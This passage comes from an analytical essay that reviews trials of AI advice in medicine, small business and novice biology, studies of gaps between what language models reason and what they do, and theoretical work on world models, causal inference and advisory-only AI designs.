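The trials scored answers differently, so the percentages in the last column are only roughly comparable. But a better arrangement seems to have helped a good deal, even with the same underlying model. Doctors using GPT-5 still achieved only about half of the possible improvement.

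In the kidney trial, there were 178 cases where the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctor ended up with the right answer in 85 of them and stayed wrong in the other 93, which Bentegeac and colleagues call "a failure of uptake". A lack of information can't explain those 93 errors, because the doctors had the correct diagnosis in front of them, and a badly worded question can't either, because nobody had to describe the case to the AI.

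The doctors changed only one of their 69 correct first answers to a wrong one after an incorrect suggestion. Doctors did worse in a trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Wrong advice from a model misled them even though they had been trained to use AI.

Some features of the kidney trial may have made the AI look more helpful than it would be in practice. The control group had no other reference sources, and the case descriptions were tidier than the information real patients provide. The AI group also did worse than the control group before seeing any suggestions, with 25.4% of first answers right. Perhaps they made less effort because they knew they would get suggestions. They also had less experience, with a median of 10 years compared with 15.

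Other trials are more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered questions about managing a patient's care, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which doctors took a course on using AI before getting access to it. They scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for doctors without AI.

AI advice has worked best where doctors are looking for something in an image. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of breast screening, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading the scans by 44%. In a trial of colonoscopy, doctors using AI found growths that can turn into cancer in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. The system flags a spot in an image the doctor is already examining, so she doesn't have to describe anything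 and can usually judge at a glance whether the spot deserves attention.

Even there, relying on advice may weaken people's own skills. In one study of colonoscopy, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards when they worked without it. The study compared two periods, not randomly assigned groups, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, it weakens the case for keeping a doctor as a check on the AI.

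### An adviser that reads over the clinician's shoulder

The doctors in these trials worked on written cases, but Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried AI advice with real patients. Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to one of OpenAI's models as the officer types them and shows an alert if the model detects a possible mistake, so the officer doesn't have to think to ask a question.

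Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Visits with the tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex, an international development news site. Penda and OpenAI both had an interest in a good result, and fewer errors do not necessarily mean healthier patients.

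*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without a decision support tool that used GPT-4o. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officers had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinical officers did not.

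However, the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the AI group's patients and 401 of the control group's, while another supplied 90 and 585. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI. The data are consistent with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have helped patients a little or not at all.

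The AI did improve the officers' recorded decisions. When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were about 1.7 times as high if the officer had the AI, and the odds for the treatment plan rose by about the same factor. Patients' results didn't clearly improve, for several possible reasons.

Treatment succeeded for about 98% of patients anyway, so few could benefit. Fourteen days is also a short time to follow them. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, an officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Without the referral, the child might have gone home and seemed well for two weeks.

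The officers also disregarded much of the advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of the most serious alerts, and the experts rated 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 71.6%. Penda neither rewarded officers for following the alerts nor required them to. This resembles the know-do gap among providers who know about rehydration salts but don't prescribe them, except that here the reminder was on the screen during the visit.

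Even when officers made good decisions, patients did not always get tested or treated. Officers with the AI identified 1,447 people as at risk of diabetes, but only 74 of them (5.1%) had a test, compared with 5.8% in the group without AI. Of patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, 17.4% started treatment in the AI group and 23.5% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Some patients may have been unable to pay or may have wanted to think about it first, and better advice to the officer would not obviously change either of these.

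These clinics already audited their officers' work, so there was less to improve than there might be elsewhere. The AI cost about 4 cents per patient and seems to have saved 15 cents on antibiotics, so even a small benefit to patients would make it worth having.

### When following the advice is the mistake

The kidney doctors would have done better to follow more of the AI's suggestions, but it seems that some business owners in Kenya would have done better to follow fewer. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave 322 of 640 entrepreneurs access to a GPT-4 adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp. One coffee seller, whose customers kept failing to pay, asked how to refuse credit politely.

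Otis and colleagues surveyed the owners about sales and profits seven times in 2023 and found no clear average effect. But owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median beforehand did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it, while those above the median may have done more than 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, the chance of seeing an effect that large if the adviser made no difference was about 2% for the loss and 9% for the gain.

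*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that stronger and weaker business owners asked similar questions and received similar answers, which mixed generic suggestions with ideas suited to the particular business. The weaker owners were more likely to act on the generic ones, cutting prices and spending more on advertising. If a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, cutting the price by 10% halves the profit on each sale, so the shop has to sell twice as many to earn the same total profit.

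This looks quite different from the trial with customer-support workers, in which the least skilled gained most. Otis and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments used well-defined tasks where an AI's suggestions were more uniformly good or bad. A shop owner with ten suggestions, two of them harmful, needs much more judgement than a support worker who accepts a decent reply.

The experiment doesn't show that an agent would have run the shops better than the weaker owners did. GPT-4 produced both good and bad suggestions, and the experiment didn't test whether an agent would have chosen better among them.

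### Novices at the bench and at the screen

A person who has received and believed good advice may still be unable to carry it out in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of biology tasks without human guidance. All could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

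The trial had only nine successes in all, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The data are consistent with AI doing anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers therefore also compared the groups on 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the AI group had succeeded at 21 of them. So the models probably did help, but mostly with getting part of the way through the task.

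Both groups rated video the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. By the last week of the trial, people who had the models considered them less helpful than they had in the second week, while people without them had become more convinced that AI would have helped.

Some of the failures came from the models, which often gave wrong specifics on one task. Others came from how people used them. In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the researchers notes that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although showing the AI a photograph might have helped to find out what had gone wrong. He thinks many people may be slow to learn to use AI well. If so, trials like this would underestimate what practised users could do.

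The result surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict it, including biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate predictions. Their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others would finish. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%. After learning the results, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in a repeat in 2030.

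Novices gained much more from AI when the whole task was on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts without it, though the experts had at most half an hour per question.

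The two studies used models of the same generation, so their results probably differ because of the tasks. The AI's answer to an on-screen task may be the finished product, as it is in customer support. The studies also measured success differently, since a laboratory participant had to succeed at three tasks in a row to be counted.

For one of the on-screen problems, the researchers gave all the participants the key scientific paper, and the AI group did no better than the control group. Much of the AI's benefit on the other problems may therefore have come from finding the right information, which is the part of a problem that advice can most easily solve.

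Zhang and colleagues' study is small, and ten of the participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed rather than random order. Still, as in medicine, the models alone often beat the novices using them. People with AI clearly beat the AI alone on one set of questions, a broad academic exam, but a few participants had found those questions online.

### What a better model would fix

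GPT-5 is the newest model in any of these trials with people, and AI companies have since released much stronger ones. Some of the failures should become less common as models improve. A better model is less likely to invent a phone number, give two people with the same headache opposite advice, or get the specifics of a laboratory task wrong.

An evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, reported that it underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The evaluation made the system choose one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. In response, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on judging how urgently a patient needs care. On an asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in only 4 of 25 attempts when it had to answer with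 a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. A good part of the reported failure may therefore have come from the way the system was tested.

The five models still picked the right level of urgency only 70.1% of the time when given messages worded as a patient might word them. The researchers wrote those messages themselves, and each model had to respond to a single message, so the figure doesn't reflect real users' mistakes or the benefit of a follow-up question.

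Asking follow-up questions is probably the most promising way to get information that users leave out. Doctors interview patients because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and a model can learn to do the same. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions before it advises. A model can also get facts without asking, as AI Consult does by reading the officer's notes. Neither method helps if the user doesn't know the answer or the officer didn't write it down.

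Getting people to accept correct advice is harder, and the kidney trial suggests that accuracy alone is not enough. To persuade a doctor, a model could make one recommendation, state its confidence, and explain which finding rules out the doctor's first idea. But a more convincing adviser will also be more convincing when it is wrong. It would have to be persuasive only when it is right, which requires an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be wrong.

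Users could instead defer to the AI. A kidney doctor who had copied GPT-5's suggestions every time would have scored 77.1%, while doctors who used their judgement scored 57.5%. This reason to defer will grow stronger as models become more accurate. But a doctor who always defers contributes nothing to the diagnosis and can't catch the AI's mistakes, much like the employee who approves 200 actions an hour.

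An agent would avoid some of these losses but not others. It could order the diabetes test as soon as an officer identified the risk, though the patient would still have to agree and somebody would have to pay for it. In Bean and colleagues' trial, an agent would have received the same incomplete symptom descriptions as the adviser. It would also have had to choose among its own suggestions, about two thirds of which were wrong, before calling an ambulance or telling the patient to stay in bed.

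## Do AI systems act on what they know?

In 93 cases, the kidney doctors kept a wrong diagnosis even though GPT-5 had shown them the right one. Researchers have found similar lapses in individual AI models, which sometimes work out the right move and then make a different one. An agent that often did this would be a poor replacement for the people who carry out an adviser's plans. But an AI adviser can fail in the same way, because answering a question is also an action, and a model can work out the right answer and then give a different one.

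To measure the gap between what an AI system knows and what it does, researchers need evidence of its knowledge that doesn't come from its performance. They have used the reasoning a model writes before acting, its answers to direct questions, and signals inside its network. The size of the gap they find depends a good deal on which evidence they use.

### The right score and the wrong button

Suppose a room has several buttons, each of which pays out random amounts around its own fixed average. A player has 50 presses and wants the highest total. If she sticks with the best button so far, she may miss a better one, but every press she spends on exploring may pay less. A standard rule gives each button a score, and the player presses the button with the highest:

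UCB = mean + c√(ln t / n)

UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". The mean is the button's average payout so far, t is the total number of presses, n is the number of times the player has pressed that button, and c sets how much weight she gives to exploring. The second term is a bonus that shrinks the more she presses the button. For a button she has never pressed, n is 0 and the bonus is infinite, so a player following the rule always tries new buttons first.

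In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2026, first published in April 2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues had a language model play 64 of these games. They used Google's Gemma 2, released in 2024, in the version with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On every turn, the model had to write down the rule, calculate the scores and act on them.

In one example, the model had pressed blue 4 times, for an average of 0.49, and green 7 times, for an average of 0.79. With c = √2 and t = 11, the scores are:

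- Blue: 0.49 + √2 × √(2.40/4) = 1.58
- Green: 0.79 + √2 × √(2.40/7) = 1.62
- Every other button: infinite

The model got the scores for blue and green slightly wrong, but it correctly gave the untried buttons infinite scores and added, "We'll explore these later". It then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed green.

Schmied and colleagues counted the reasoning as right if it gave the highest score to the right button, which it did about 89% of the time (the paper also says 87%, and its detailed results add up to 90%). When the reasoning was right, the model pressed the right button only 24% of the time. It pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 64% of the time, and some other button 12% of the time. Stronger instructions, such as telling the model that an infinite score beats any other, made little difference.

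These percentages may come largely from one repeated mistake. As long as some button remains untried, the rule is to try it on the next turn. A model that gives that button an infinite score but doesn't press it for 40 turns in a row produces 40 cases of correct reasoning followed by a wrong action.

The model may also not have known what to do. It had all the scores it needed, but its reasoning ended in the false statement that green had the highest score, and it acted on that. The model is closer to Lewis Carroll's pupil, who accepts the premises without drawing the conclusion, than to a nurse who knows she should wash her hands and doesn't.

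Schmied and colleagues found that further training helped. They used reinforcement learning on smaller versions of Gemma 2, rewarding them for high payouts. In a ten-button game, this raised the share of buttons the smallest version tried from about 40% to just over 50%. An extra reward for pressing new buttons raised it to 70%. Training on records of a program that followed the rule worked better still, and the model then played about as well as the program. They say that reinforcement learning narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but they measured the gap only in the largest version, because the smaller ones struggled to calculate the scores. Their results show only that training made the smaller versions explore more and mostly play better.

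Newer models seem to act on their own reasoning more often, at least in medicine. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues gave nine models 2,005 decisions about treating cancer. Eight of the models came out between December 2025 and April 2026. In 3% to 9% of the decisions, depending on the model, the reasoning contained the correct next step but the final answer was incorrect. A program identified these cases by matching words, so they could include some where the model merely listed the right step among several options.

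Even the best of the nine models was fully correct on only about 34% of the decisions, so this gap accounts for at most about one in seven of any model's failures. Some of the other failures may be due to the answer key. For 419 of the decisions, the "correct" answer was what the doctor in a published case report had done, and journals tend to publish unusual cases.

Making models readier to commit to a decision can make them less safe. Zhang and colleagues describe two of the nine models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, as tuned for decisiveness. These two made unsafe commitments three to five times as often as the others, for example by choosing a treatment when they should have asked for a missing test result, and they scored no better overall.

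### Asked and unasked

A model may also have knowledge that it uses only when somebody asks for it. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) collected science questions that have no valid answer. In one, some decks of cards contain 543 clubs, Jake holds 561 of them and returns 111, and the question is how many clubs are in the deck. GPT-4 calculated 543 − 561 + 111 and answered 93. When the researchers asked whether the question had a problem, it replied that Jake couldn't hold more clubs than there were.

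GPT-4 recognised the flaw in 88.1% of 1,000 such questions when asked to look for one, but in 34.9% when simply told to answer. For Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 95.0% and 10.8%. Hinting that the question might have a problem raised GPT-4's rate from 34.9% to only 48.6%.

The higher figures probably overstate what the models knew. All 1,000 questions were flawed, so a model that found fault with everything would have scored 100%. Asking whether something is wrong also prompts the model to look for a flaw, which the plain question doesn't. Still, people who want advice seldom ask whether their own question makes sense, so a business owner whose plan rests on a mistaken assumption needs an adviser that points it out unprompted. These models weren't asked to act in the world, so taking away their ability to act would not have fixed their failure to point out flaws.

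In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied 18 models, most of them newer, that could use tools such as search engines and databases. They asked each model which tools a task required, separately let it do the task as it liked, and compared its answer with its behaviour. For example, a model asked to name the capital of France and report today's weather there should need a tool only for the weather.

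On tasks that always need a tool, one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 seemed to know more than it acted on. In 43.9% of cases, it chose the right tools when asked but not when doing the task, while the reverse happened in 1.3%. In a version that reasons at length before acting, the figures were 4.3% and 2.4%, so the difference fell from about 43 percentage points to 2.

Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, had a difference of about 45 points on the same tasks. On tasks that needed tools for only some parts, GPT-5 identified the right tools but then used the wrong ones, or too many, in 74% of cases. On tasks that needed no tools, the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized this but used a tool anyway in 42% of cases.

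Li and colleagues count an unnecessary tool call as an error, which seems harsh. Claude solved 96% of the tasks that needed no tools, so the extra calls added time and expense but rarely spoiled the result. An unnecessary call may also be reasonable caution, as when an accountant uses a calculator to check a sum she could do in her head.

### Information that never reaches the answer

A network may hold useful information that appears neither in its reasoning nor in its answers. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5, a small model with 7 billion parameters, 400 medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard such as an overdose. The model's answers caught 65 of the hazards, or 45.1%. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates whether a case is hazardous from the numbers inside the network as it processes the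 case. Given a random hazardous case and a random case without a hazard, the probe scored the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time, a measure known as AUROC.

Basu and colleagues subtract the 45.1% from the AUROC and report a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures are not on the same scale. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 50%. It measures how well the scores rank the cases, regardless of how high a score must be to trigger a warning. The 45.1% is the share of hazards caught by one set of yes-or-no decisions. A smoke detector that gives a higher reading for every fire than for any piece of burnt toast has an AUROC of 100%, but it may still miss half the fires if the alarm is set to ring only at very high readings.

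There is a way to put the model's answers on the probe's scale. Pick one hazardous and one safe case at random, see which of them the model flagged, and toss a coin if it flagged both or neither. The chance of ranking the pair correctly is the average of the share of hazards it flagged and the share of safe cases it left alone, which was 84.4%:

(45.1% + 84.4%) / 2 = 64.8%

The gap is then about 33 points. The comparison still puts the answers at some disadvantage, because a yes or no can't express degrees of concern.

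Part of the remaining gap may reflect differences in writing style rather than medicine. Doctors had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 safe ones were real messages from patients. A probe that could only tell doctors' writing from patients' would have an AUROC of about 83%. Basu and colleagues' probe could have relied on style, but it is unclear how much it did.

If the model had knowledge that it failed to use, strengthening the relevant signals should have improved its answers. Basu and colleagues tried this in several ways. The most successful corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but spoiled 4 of the 65 correct warnings. Another method strengthened 20 of the signals most closely associated with hazards and changed nothing. A probe may therefore pick up information that has little effect on the answer, just as a doctor may recognise an illness from how a man walks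 when the man himself doesn't know he is ill.

Showing users the probe's estimate might work better than correcting the model. A company could attach a probe to an AI adviser and display a warning whenever the estimate was high, provided someone had first tested the probe on cases where style offered no clues.

### Carrying out a supplied plan

In all these studies, the model had to decide what to do as well as do it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues removed the need to decide in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave language models a list that paired words with numbers, then named words from the list turn by turn. The model had to look up each number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and the total is 50, the next answer is 62. The model had the complete solution from the start, so any errors came from executing it.

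Many models were almost perfect on the first step but went wrong as the turns mounted up, and larger models lasted longer than small ones. Slips compound over a long task, as refusals did in Oakland, but here the accuracy of each step also fell. Models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained some, and the more wrong totals the researchers planted in it, the worse the models did. Larger models had this problem too. Models that reason before answering did not, and GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps in one go.

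This is better evidence of a gap between knowing and doing than the button game, because the models had clearly reached a conclusion. But most people would also lose track adding a thousand numbers in their heads, and would use a calculator. An agent that can run programs can similarly write a few lines of code to do the adding.

As of late 2026, the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such tasks can take hundreds of steps, and an agent that ignored its own correct reasoning as often as Gemma 2 did would be unlikely to finish one. The results for Gemma 2 and GPT-4 no longer describe the leading models. Developers have since rewarded models on a large scale for completing tasks, which is roughly the remedy that Schmied and colleagues tried on small models.

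Finished software doesn't prove that the gap between knowing and acting has closed, though. A programming agent can run its code, see an error and try again, so it may fail to act on many of its correct conclusions and still deliver a working program. An agent that chooses a cancer treatment doesn't get such quick feedback. The oncology results suggest that a small gap remained in such decisions in the spring of 2026.

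When an AI adviser reasons correctly but recommends something else, the user has a chance to notice if the adviser shows its reasoning, whereas an agent may have finished acting before anybody reads its reasoning. Somebody who read Gemma 2's scores could have seen that green did not have the highest one. But they would need time to read the scores and enough knowledge of the subject to recognise which part was right.

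### What a capable agent must know

Some systems act well with very little knowledge. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without any information about how heat spreads. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025) that an agent can't get by like this if it has to achieve many different goals. A world model, in their sense, gives the probability that each action will lead to each outcome. Their theorem says that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain such a model, because somebody could reconstruct one from its choices. The main assumptions are:

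- The world has a limited number of possible states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- For every goal in a large class, the agent's chance of success is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

For example, if an agent must succeed at least 90% as often as a perfect agent, and a perfect agent would achieve some goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

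The proof gives the agent goals that force it to bet. Suppose a lever sometimes releases a ball. The agent can satisfy its goal by pressing a red button and then getting at most r balls from 100 pulls of the lever, or by pressing a blue button and then getting more than r. Its first press shows which result it treats as more likely. It should choose blue when r is very low and red when r is very high. If it switches at r = 30, it is acting as if each pull has about a 30% chance of releasing a ball. An observer can recover the whole model by repeating this for every action and outcome.

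Longer goals reveal more, just as 100 tosses reveal more about a coin than 10 do. Making the goals four times as long roughly halves the reconstruction's largest possible error. An agent that only has to get the next step right does not need a world model. It may always try the right key first without having any estimate of whether that key works 30% or 90% of the time.

Real agents don't meet these conditions exactly. A programming agent sees only some of the files at once, other people may change them while it works, and nobody would normally give it goals about red and blue buttons. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that a very capable general agent knows a lot about its surroundings, but doesn't prove this for any product on sale.

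It also doesn't show how the agent stores its model or whether the agent can describe any of it. An agent could behave exactly as if the lever worked 30% of the time and still be unable to report that figure. AlphaZero played chess using ideas that grandmasters had to work out from its moves. So a system that acts well across many goals may have a lot of knowledge and still give poor advice.

### From a world model to an action

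The theorem doesn't imply the converse, that a system with an accurate world model can achieve goals. A program that stores only the rules of chess can compute the position any move leads to, so it is a perfect model of the board, but it has no way of choosing a move.

Suppose a city has a computer simulation that accurately predicts how long any drive will take. To turn it into a driver, engineers would have to add several things:

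1. A goal, such as reaching the station by nine.
2. A method of choosing, such as a search that tries many routes in the simulation and keeps the best.
3. Sensors that show where the car is and what is around it.
4. Control of the steering, accelerator and brakes.
5. A loop that repeats the process as the traffic changes.

The search can be the hardest part, as it is in chess. A search also needs a better model than forecasting does. Suppose 100 routes all actually take 40 minutes, and the simulation's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of two minutes. The fastest estimate will typically be about 35 minutes, because the search picks the route whose time the simulation underestimates most. A forecast for one route chosen in advance doesn't have this problem.

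Much of what a language model needs to act on its knowledge is already in place. The user's request supplies the goal, and the model has learned in training to propose a sensible next action. A short loop of code, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls a "harness", carries out the actions.

LawZero's predictor would not have that tendency to choose actions. To make it act, someone would have to supply a goal and a search procedure as well as a harness. Tallinn's "master" program does this in a crude way. It could easily search a short list of actions, but for a plan with hundreds of steps it would have to query the predictor about an enormous number of combinations, or use another AI to suggest the promising ones.

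## Can unknown solutions be found without acting?

Tallinn's "master" program would query the predictor for the outcome of each possible action. Sometimes no record could supply the answer, because several theories fit everything anyone has observed and differ only on what would happen if somebody intervened. The argument for advisory-only AI depends on the assumption that people can do the intervening and won't miss many discoveries under this arrangement.

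### What watching can't settle

Suppose an old machine has two lights. An observer finds both on 40% of the time, both off 40% of the time, and each on alone 10% of the time. The left light may control the right one, or the right may control the left. Either arrangement could produce these same percentages, so another year of watching would not favour one theory over the other.

The theories make different predictions when an engineer connects the left light to a battery so that it stays on. Researchers write this as do(X = 1), meaning that somebody sets X to 1 instead of observing that it is 1.

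- If X causes Y, then Y = 1 with probability 0.8.
- If Y causes X, then Y = 1 with probability 0.5, because holding the left light on does nothing to the right one.

A system that only observes, and considers the theories equally likely, has to average them:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

That is the best estimate available, but it is wrong whichever theory is true. One experiment decides between them. With the left light held on, the engineer checks the right one at 100 well-separated moments and finds it on about 80 times or about 50. (A hidden timer that drives both lights would also give about 50. To rule that out, she would have to hold the right light on as well.)

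In such a case, LawZero's Scientist AI "rests in that ambiguity", as Fornasiere and colleagues put it. It would answer 65% and stop there. A user could still get the experiment out of it by asking how likely the right light is to be on more than 65 times out of 100 if somebody holds the left one on. The system would answer about 50%, and because the result could so easily go either way, the experiment is worth running. But the user has to think of the question, unless the part of the system that generates hypotheses suggests it.

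The problem with the two lights is a general one. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that observations virtually always leave the effects of interventions undetermined, and that more data or computing power does not help. In an example they invented, the survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take a certain drug than among those who don't. Yet if everybody had to take it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug looks good in the records because doctors gave it to the patients it helps.

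Researchers can sometimes tell cause from effect without intervening if they add assumptions. Suppose rain and a sprinkler on a timer are unrelated to each other, but both are associated with wet pavement. The wet pavement is then presumably the effect, because if it caused both, rain and sprinkler would tend to occur together. This reasoning assumes there is no hidden cause, and it needs at least three variables. With only two, *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) notes that observers have to assume something more specific, such as the form that random errors take. Mooij and Peters (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, tested methods of this kind on 100 real pairs from fields such as meteorology and medicine. One of the best methods picked the right direction about 63% of the time, give or take 10 points, compared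 with 50% for random guessing.

An AI adviser can do better than these methods by reading the results of experiments that people have already run. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that without causal assumptions or actions of its own, the system can't work out what causes what. A commenter replied that causes generally come before their effects, and that people are usually right when they say one thing causes another. The poster answered that a system relying on this would be indexing knowledge, not doing science. That seems too narrow a view of science, since theorists often explain other people's experiments. But a model can't use a measurement that nobody has made, as *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) points out, so the poster is right about causes that nobody has tested.

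A system can learn to plan experiments without ever running one. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained a network to imitate records of an expert. The expert first changed each of five variables in turn to see the effects, then used what it had found to raise one of them as high as possible. In the training records, variable D never influenced variable E. The researchers then tested the network on systems where D was an important cause of E. The network experimented, found the link and came close to the best possible score. Follow-up tests showed that it could not have done this just by watching and still had to intervene in each new system. This is fairly good news for an adviser, which can learn from reading how to choose experiments that a person then carries out.

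### What choosing the next question is worth

Experiments are more useful when each one can depend on the result of the last. Suppose a cable has a million numbered junctions and has broken somewhere. A signal reaches every junction before the break and none after it. An engineer who tests the middle junction learns which half contains the break. She then tests the middle of that half, and so on. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, she needs only 20 tests.

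If she has to choose all her tests beforehand, she needs 999,999. If she skipped a junction, she couldn't tell whether the signal first fails there or at the next one. *Interactive Submodular Set Cover* (2010) uses a search like this to show that a plan fixed in advance can require exponentially more tests than one that adapts.

*Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2022) treats the number of rounds of testing as a scale from passive learning to fully adaptive questioning. In each round, the engineer runs a batch of tests at the same time and looks at the results before choosing the next batch. In two rounds, for instance, she can test every thousandth junction and then every junction in the stretch that contains the break.

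| Rounds | Tests in all |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 999,999 |
| 2 | 1,998 |
| 3 | 297 |
| 6 | 54 |
| 20 | 20 |

The results in the table don't depend on who runs the tests. If an AI chose each batch and a team of people ran it, they would find the break with just as few tests. The AI only needs to see the results of each batch before choosing the next. Three exchanges between the AI and the team are enough to save more than 99.9% of the work, but if each test is expensive, the further drop from 297 tests to 20 matters too.

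Testing in batches can reduce the number of finds far more in other searches. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) describes a search in which each early result shows where to look next. Someone who tests in batches wastes most of each batch, because they learn the right direction only once it is complete. The number of finds can then fall almost in proportion to the size of the batch. The researchers built this extreme example for a proof, and real drug searches probably lie somewhere between it and the cable.

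In some problems, adapting each attempt to earlier results gains nothing. If Ann tries a wrong code on her safe, she learns only that this code is wrong. Lecture notes from the University of Washington call this a needle-in-a-haystack problem and state that nothing beats exhaustive search. In other problems, designing better experiments helps more than adapting to results. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) considers how to find all the causal links among N variables. If researchers can change only one variable at a time, they may need N − 1 experiments, and adapting does not improve on that worst case. If they can change any number at once, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough. For 1,024 genes, that is 11 experiments instead of 1,023. The result assumes that there are no hidden causes or feedback loops, which is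 a strong assumption for genes. Still, an adviser that knew this method would save a laboratory a great deal of work without running any experiments itself.

### Does thinking need action too?

In an essay, Gwern argues that acting makes a system better at learning, starting with examples from statistics. A medical trial that checks its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. But most of the essay's examples happen inside a computer, such as a neural network choosing which part of a picture to examine closely or which data to learn from. Gwern counts these choices as actions and concludes that a system that can't make them will be less intelligent than one that can.

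The conclusion is plausible, but it applies less to advisory-only AI than it seems to. Such an AI can still choose which part of a picture to look at. It has to give up only the actions on Gwern's list that reach beyond its own computer, such as running an experiment.

A design that also removes goals from the system's thinking, as LawZero wants to do for its predictor, faces a further objection. Arbital's *Advanced nonagent* describes an AI that only computes and outputs probabilities. Such a system might be what Arbital calls "Safe but useless, much like a rock", because it has no way to "select the best thought to think next". A mathematician with an hour and a hundred possible approaches to a proof has to pick the most promising by considering what each is likely to achieve, which is a small piece of goal-directed planning. A system that couldn't do this might waste the hour.

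Arbital describes this as a way such a design could fail, but gives no evidence that it would. LawZero leaves that job to the generator. This seems to meet the objection, but it means that part of the system picks its thoughts for a purpose. The purpose could be harmless. A chess program chooses which lines to examine in order to win, and its goal doesn't extend beyond the game. But harder problems seem to require more of this selection, and mathematics now provides some very hard examples.

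### Mathematics without a laboratory

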